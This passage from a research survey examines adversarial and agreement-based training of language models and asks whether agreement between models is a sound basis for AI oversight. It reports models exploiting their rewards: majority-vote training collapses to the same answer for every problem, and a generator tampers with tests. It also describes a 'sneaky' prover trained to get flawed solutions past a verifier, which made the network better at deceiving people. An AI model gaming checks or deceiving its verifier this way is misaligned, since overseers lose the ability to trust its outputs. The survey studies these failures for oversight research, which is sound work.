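Gradient noise is also less of a problem, because a group of eight or sixteen responses supplies a baseline for each prompt and a pretrained generator has less to learn from each reward. GRPO's rescaling also helps when the discriminator is too strong. In *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) had one model generate practice problems and judge whether problems were real. After one round, it gave real problems an average score above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2, a gap that could have stalled the generator in SeqGAN. Wu and colleagues standardised the scores within each batch, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 68.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

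The KL penalty seems to have mattered less than one might expect. GAD used a very small one, and VARL used none in two of its three tasks. Damani and colleagues needed one for stories only because the Llama model trained unstably without it. More generally, they write that they reduced instability "through engineering effort but did not eliminate it".

The tasks have changed as well. SeqGAN had to reproduce the full variety of a corpus without a prompt. A chatbot, program repairer or maths solver starts from a prompt and needs only one good response, so less varied output barely lowers its score, as with ColdGANs. The newer results are therefore more useful in practice, but they provide less evidence on the older question of whether an adversary can teach a model the full distribution of real text.

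### The older standard

By 2019, Caccia and colleagues and others had set a standard for fair comparisons, which should measure variety as well as quality and let the likelihood-trained model sample at a lower temperature.

Chi's and Cai's groups report no measure of variety. This matters more for GAD, whose ideal objective favours narrow output, than for RARO on maths problems. PARED's comparison of feature distributions would detect some loss of variety, but only in its eight features. Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of their generator's predictions and found that training barely changed it. This suggests that the generator avoided the collapse that policy gradients often cause, but it does not show whether the model can still solve a problem in different ways.

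Wu and colleagues report no mode collapse, but if anything their evidence suggests that it occurred. Of their generated maths problems, 28% began with the words "A bakery". They note that the problems diverge later and that the untrained model showed a similar pattern. But the generated problems should be compared with the real ones, and it would be surprising if more than a quarter of those featured a bakery.

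VARL comes closest to the older standard. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Damani and colleagues then computed how varied the labels were and how much their frequencies differed from those of human stories. VARL did far better than RLVR on both measures, even when RLVR had a KL penalty. But the test overlaps heavily with the training, because VARL's discriminator took summaries of plot, style and tone as input. The measures also treat each feature separately, so a model could do well on them while reusing the same few plots.

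Almost none of these papers report results across a range of sampling temperatures. GAD and VARL used a temperature of 0.8 throughout, and Liu and colleagues evaluated at 0.6. Nobody tested whether the maximum-likelihood student that GAD was compared with would have caught up at 0.5. Such a test needs no further training, and in 2018 it was enough to overturn the published ranking of text GANs. The choice of temperature could hardly explain VARL's results on the flawed verifier or its small program edits, because plain fine-tuning produced equally small edits with much lower accuracy. But it might explain GAD's lead of 1.5 points.

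Likelihood training is no longer a neutral baseline for variety, either. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) measured the variety of characters, settings and genres in stories written by language models. Larger models wrote more varied stories when they had only learned to predict text, but generally less varied ones after instruction tuning. In the researchers' own supervised fine-tuning experiments, variety fell as the model fitted the fine-tuning data more closely, and it fell further when they added more data. Forward KL makes a model cover its training data, and fine-tuning data are much narrower than the web. An adversarial method could therefore match a fine-tuned model's variety and still have lost most of what the original model could write.

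## What the history implies for oversight based on agreement

Text GANs set a discriminator against the generator and performed worse than models trained by maximum likelihood. The consensus game gave the generator and discriminator the same payoff and improved a language model's answers. These two results do not by themselves show that agreement between a generator and a judge is a sound basis for overseeing AI systems. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) draw a similar contrast in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They say the GAN objective leads the two models to disagree, whereas their own method trains a model to agree with itself.

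Oversight based on agreement is practical because a program can check whether a model accepts its own answer, or whether several models give the same answer, even when the question is too hard for people to label the answers themselves. But agreement is evidence of correctness only if the models are more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

### A reference outside the game

When a text GAN succeeds, its discriminator does no better than chance because the generator's output matches human writing. That output can still be false, since a perfect imitation would repeat common human mistakes. But human writing is a standard that does not depend on what the two networks have learned.

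The players in the consensus game have no outside labels, and they get the same reward for agreeing that Obama was born in Nairobi as for agreeing on the correct answer. The method therefore relies on the language model's initial judgments being mostly right. Jacob and colleagues cite evidence that larger models can be more prone to repeat popular falsehoods. If the model repeats such a falsehood, both players start with the same error, and the game makes them more confident in it.

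A small calculation shows how misleading agreement can be. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers. The value of the judge's approval then depends on how many wrong answers it accepts:

| Wrong answers accepted | Rate of agreement | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 91% |
| 50% | 78% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% |

The worst judge agrees with the generator most often, and its approval carries no information. The rate of agreement alone does not show whether the generator has improved or the judge now makes the same errors.

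### Why the decline says little about truth

Text GANs declined mainly because their gradients were noisy, their early results rested on misleading metrics, and maximum likelihood was an easier objective. None of this shows whether opposition or cooperation is better at finding true answers. The noise comes from rewarding sampled words with a single number, so it would also affect a cooperative game that used REINFORCE. The consensus game avoids it because it never trains the language model. The misleading metrics measured how closely output resembled real text, not whether it was true. Maximum likelihood has no second network, so its success doesn't show that cooperation works better than opposition.

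Cooperation has not always done better either. Lu's cooperative training did worse than maximum likelihood on real text, and the consensus game barely helped when the model had to write its own answers. By contrast, VARL's adversary, helped by mostly honest demonstrations, nearly eliminated cheating on a flawed test.

Other lessons from text GANs do apply to oversight based on agreement, because they concern optimisation in general. A single score can improve while a model's output loses most of its variety, as happened with BLEU. A generator that trains against a fixed judge tends to exploit the judge's flaws, whether the judge scores origin or correctness. Results also depend heavily on the pretrained starting point. SeqGAN needed it to earn useful rewards, and the consensus game needs it to choose between the true convention and the swapped one.

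### Training a model to agree with itself

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but called "7+8=15" false. Li and colleagues built a test of whether a model's answers as a generator agree with its verdicts as a validator. A model could pass a simpler version of the test by approving everything, so for some tasks the researchers randomly ask the generator for either a right or a deliberately wrong answer, and the validator's verdict has to match the request. For other tasks, the validator chooses between two options in random order. Guessing scores 50% in both cases. GPT-4 scored 76%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, scored 60%.

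To raise consistency, the researchers collected Alpaca's answers and verdicts, discarded the pairs that disagreed, and trained the model on the rest by maximum likelihood. They then repeated the process with data from the improved model. No step used correct labels. Over three rounds, average consistency across six tasks rose from 65% to 94%. The starting figure is 65% rather than 60% because, on two of the tasks, the model could now reason before answering. Training on all the pairs instead left consistency at 63%.

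Accuracy improved as well, which is good evidence for agreement as a filter. The generator's average score rose from 64% to 77% after two rounds, and the validator's rose from 80% to 88%. On general-knowledge questions, answers that the validator accepted matched the reference about 10% more often than those it rejected. But in the third round the generator's average slipped to 74% while consistency kept rising. Most of the drop came from one task, in which the model had to change one number in a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the result became 52:

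| Training | Consistency | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Round 1 | 82.4% | 63.1% | 96.5% |
| Round 2 | 96.9% | 62.5% | 95.2% |
| Round 3 | 97.0% | 47.5% | 96.3% |

The last row is hard to explain unless the generator and validator had come to share errors. Half of the requests are for a right answer, and the generator gets fewer than half of those right. A validator that judged 96% of the generator's answers correctly could therefore agree with it at most about 72% of the time, even if every deliberately wrong answer was wrong. The same calculation for the untrained model gives 71%, which is what Li and colleagues measured. By round 3, the validator was probably accepting most of the generator's mistakes, although it did well on its own test questions. Another possible explanation is that the accuracy figures come from questions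 of differing difficulty, but the close match before training makes this less likely.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, extended agreement from single answers to whole sets of labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searches for the set of true-or-false labels D that maximises

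$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label y from its claim x and all the other labelled claims. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The program starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the result if the score improves, and sometimes if it doesn't. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

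The table compares this with fine-tuning the same Llama models on other labels. The reference labels are correct answers in the first three rows and ordinary human annotations in the last.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Sex of a blog's author | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
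| More helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

These results are impressive, especially for misconceptions, where a model might have agreed with itself on popular falsehoods. On the blog task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so coherence brought out an ability that their labels would not have. Wen's group, most of whom work at Anthropic, also used the method to train a reward model for a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, but it did worse on maths and code. Another Claude reward model did the scoring, so this comparison is not fully independent.

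The contradiction rules matter because mutual prediction has a degenerate solution in which every claim has the same label, so each label is easy to predict from the others. Without the rules, the search almost always ended this way when comparing replies. This is much like mode collapse, and again it does not show up in the score that the program maximises.

Coherence also does not determine which concept the model's labels should express. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Nothing pointed the model to that criterion, and the method did no better than chance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests the more worrying case in which a dataset has a prominent feature unrelated to truth. That feature misled all the label-free methods in the study, and combining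 several predictors only partly helped. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealised data, and that such failures "could happen silently" without correct labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for these mixed results. It proves that such training works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. Agreement can then bring out what the model has learned, but it cannot correct the model's errors.

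### Majority votes as rewards

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used agreement as a reward for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each maths problem. The most common final answer became the label, and each solution received a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise.

The method worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on unseen competition problems was roughly double its accuracy before training and matched that of a model trained with correct answers. On the hardest set, of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model began to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer for every problem. Its reward rose sharply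 at that point because identical answers always agree.

The objective makes both the early gains and the collapse possible. If a model answers a question with 12 in 40% of samples, 15 in 35% and 18 in 25%, the reward pushes the share of 12s towards 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority voting drives a model towards its own most likely answer, right or wrong. This helps if the model's most common answer is usually right. But a model can earn the maximum reward more simply by giving every question the same answer.

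Other studies found similar failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only one model, specialised in mathematics, remained stable in long training with majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the collapse can be hard to notice, because the model's reasoning stays orderly and its scores on other tasks barely change, but it inserts a consistent wrong answer at the end.

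Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed it considerably. Holding back 1% of the problems with their correct answers was enough to show when to stop training. Taking the votes from the original model and never updating them kept training stable, with about the same accuracy.

Fixed votes succeed even though a discriminator resists exploitation better when it keeps learning. These findings are compatible because a discriminator and an updated vote learn from different data. GAD's discriminator retrains on the student's latest responses and on the teacher's, which do not change when the student does. A vote that is updated along with the model has no such fixed reference, so the model's errors carry over into the vote.

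### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Majority votes can work as training labels even if they are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch of problems. Each training step adds up the gradients from hundreds of problems and changes the parameters that all of them share. A wrong label on one problem does little damage unless other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

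This follows from how vectors add. If B vectors each have length s, and the average cosine between pairs of them is ρ, their sum has length

$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

A larger batch shrinks random errors relative to the correct gradient, but not shared ones. Unrelated vectors have ρ = 0, so their sum grows only with the square root of B, while any positive ρ eventually makes the sum grow in proportion to B. For example, suppose the correct gradients have an average cosine of 0.01 and a fifth of the problems have wrong labels. If the resulting errors are unrelated, their sum is 24% as long as the correct gradient in a batch of 250 and 9% in a batch of 2,500. If the errors have an average cosine of 0.04, the figure is about 40% in both batches.

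Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels for the same set of answers in two ways. First, they reversed rewards at random. Then they reversed the same share using one rule for every problem, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the correct one. A value of 1 means the updates point the same way, although estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

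| Wrong rewards | Random errors | Errors from a shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 31% of rewards were wrong, errors from the shared rule moved the model slightly away from the correct direction, while random errors did no measurable harm to it. The errors in real majority votes behaved like random ones. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, the expected update from votes was indistinguishable from the correct one.

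Wen's group seems to have found the reverse. When both sets of labels were equally accurate, random mistakes did more harm than the mistakes in the coherent labels. But the group put the labels in the model's prompt, and the 160 used in one task may be too few for random errors to cancel out.

Although training on votes started in the right direction, it improved the model less than training on correct labels did. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single answers to unseen maths problems had risen by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with correct labels. The gap was larger for the most common of 64 sampled answers, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by voting. Wilson and colleagues also found that small errors accumulated from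 step to step slightly faster than chance would predict. Their runs ended long before the point where Shafayat's model collapsed.

### Different models, the same errors

An obvious remedy for shared errors is to use a different model as the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard argument for voting. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Under those conditions, the majority of 15 models that are each right 80% of the time would be right 99.6% of the time.

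Real models are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting often failed to select it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models on another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different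 designs.

These figures do not show directly how far to trust agreement, because that also depends on how often both models are wrong at once. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Then 96% of their shared answers are right if their errors are independent, but only 87% if they err on exactly the same questions. Kim and colleagues found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that were both wrong on about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer on nearly all of them.

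Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that combines both effects:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, weighted by their probabilities for each option, and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42.

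Nine judge models marked written answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Across 130 models, more accurate models resembled each other more. If this continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence just as their work becomes harder for people to check.

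Differences between models can also help in training. Goel's group trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved most when the two models in a pair had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the group controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

### Helpful and deceptive provers

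An overseer does not have to choose between pure cooperation and pure opposition. In a prover–verifier game, one model writes solutions and another estimates whether they are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to play it on school maths problems with known answers. Each round has two stages:

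1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. A larger prover learns to play two roles, which the program assigns at random. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The helpful prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution, while the sneaky prover gains when the verifier is wrong. The known answers rule out a false convention like "Nairobi", because accepting a wrong solution raises the verifier's loss even if the prover agrees.

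Kirchner and colleagues set two goals for the game. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Agreement-based training aims at something like completeness, but soundness requires a search for wrong answers that the judge would accept, which is the sneaky prover's role.

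Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew subtler. One network plays both roles, so the training also made that network better at deceiving people.

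The game also produced less accurate solutions than training only for correct answers, a drawback the researchers call a legibility tax. But training only for correct answers produced solutions that people found hard to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training a solver only for correctness and using a separate translator to turn its solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that, at equilibrium, the translator's output is both faithful to the original solution and checkable.

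Kirchner and colleagues used correct answers in all their training, so their results cannot show whether a deceptive prover would help without correct answers. Experiments on debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, come closer to testing this. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and others in which debaters trained only to persuade, without correct labels, still helped non-expert judges, and a 2022 study by Parrish and others that found no benefit for human judges with little time. Most of these experiments use questions about a story, and the debaters support their claims with verified quotations, so the judge has an outside reference even though nobody supplies the answer.

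The way a designer combines an adversary with an outside check can determine whether the combination works. In VARL, Damani and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's score by the test result, so a generator that tampered with the test earned almost no reward once the discriminator had learned to recognise such answers. When they added the two instead, the generator could still earn a reward by tampering, even after the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

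### The best case for each

Checking for agreement takes little computation, requires no labels and can work on questions that people answer badly. Shafayat's method needed no extra computation because reinforcement learning already samples many answers to each question. If errors are mostly unrelated, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes in mathematics, agreement can supply much of the information that correct labels would. Disagreement is more dependable, because when two models give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one is wrong, however similar the models are. An overseer with little time could therefore check the disagreements first.

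The reason to use an adversary is that agreement cannot reveal an error that the generator and the judge share, so an overseer who relies on agreement would leave that error unchecked. Such errors seem to become more common as models improve, and an adversary is rewarded for finding them. But the adversary is useful only when something else, such as a known answer, a test or a verified quotation, can settle whether it has found a real error. Without such a reference, opposition is not enough. An adversarial version of the consensus game, for example, would end in uninformative answers.

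The set of expert-checked answers need not be large. If experts checked 200 randomly chosen answers on which the models agreed and found 90% of them right, the standard error would be about two percentage points. Without such a check, overseers relying on agreement have to assume how often agreed answers are right. Experts can't provide this check for questions they can't settle even with time and help, and the choice between agreement and opposition matters most for those questions.

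### An experiment that would separate them

Existing experiments vary one part of the problem at a time. Wilson and colleagues compared random and shared errors, but they used no adversary and measured only how the corrupted labels affected a single update. Kirchner and colleagues used an adversary but always had correct answers. A decisive experiment would vary the payoff, the reference and the kind of error together.

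An experiment could start with two copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would fine-tune the first on documents that repeat a single false rule, so that it gets 20% of a set of questions wrong for the same reason. They would fine-tune the second on many unrelated falsehoods that cause the same number of errors. They would then train each copy in four ways. In two, a generator and a judge would share a reward, and in the other two, opposing debaters would argue before a judge. One version of each setup would include a few hundred correct labels, and the other would include none. Throughout training, hidden answers would let the researchers track accuracy, agreement, variety and the share of agreed answers that are right.

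If agreement is a sound basis for oversight, the label-free generator and judge should become more accurate even when both start with the same false rule. If the objections are right, they should improve only when they start with unrelated falsehoods. When they share a false rule, their confidence in it should rise with their agreement. The debaters would show whether opposition can expose a shared error without labels. If only the versions with labels recover from the false rule, then the outside reference that labels provide matters more than whether the models cooperate or compete.
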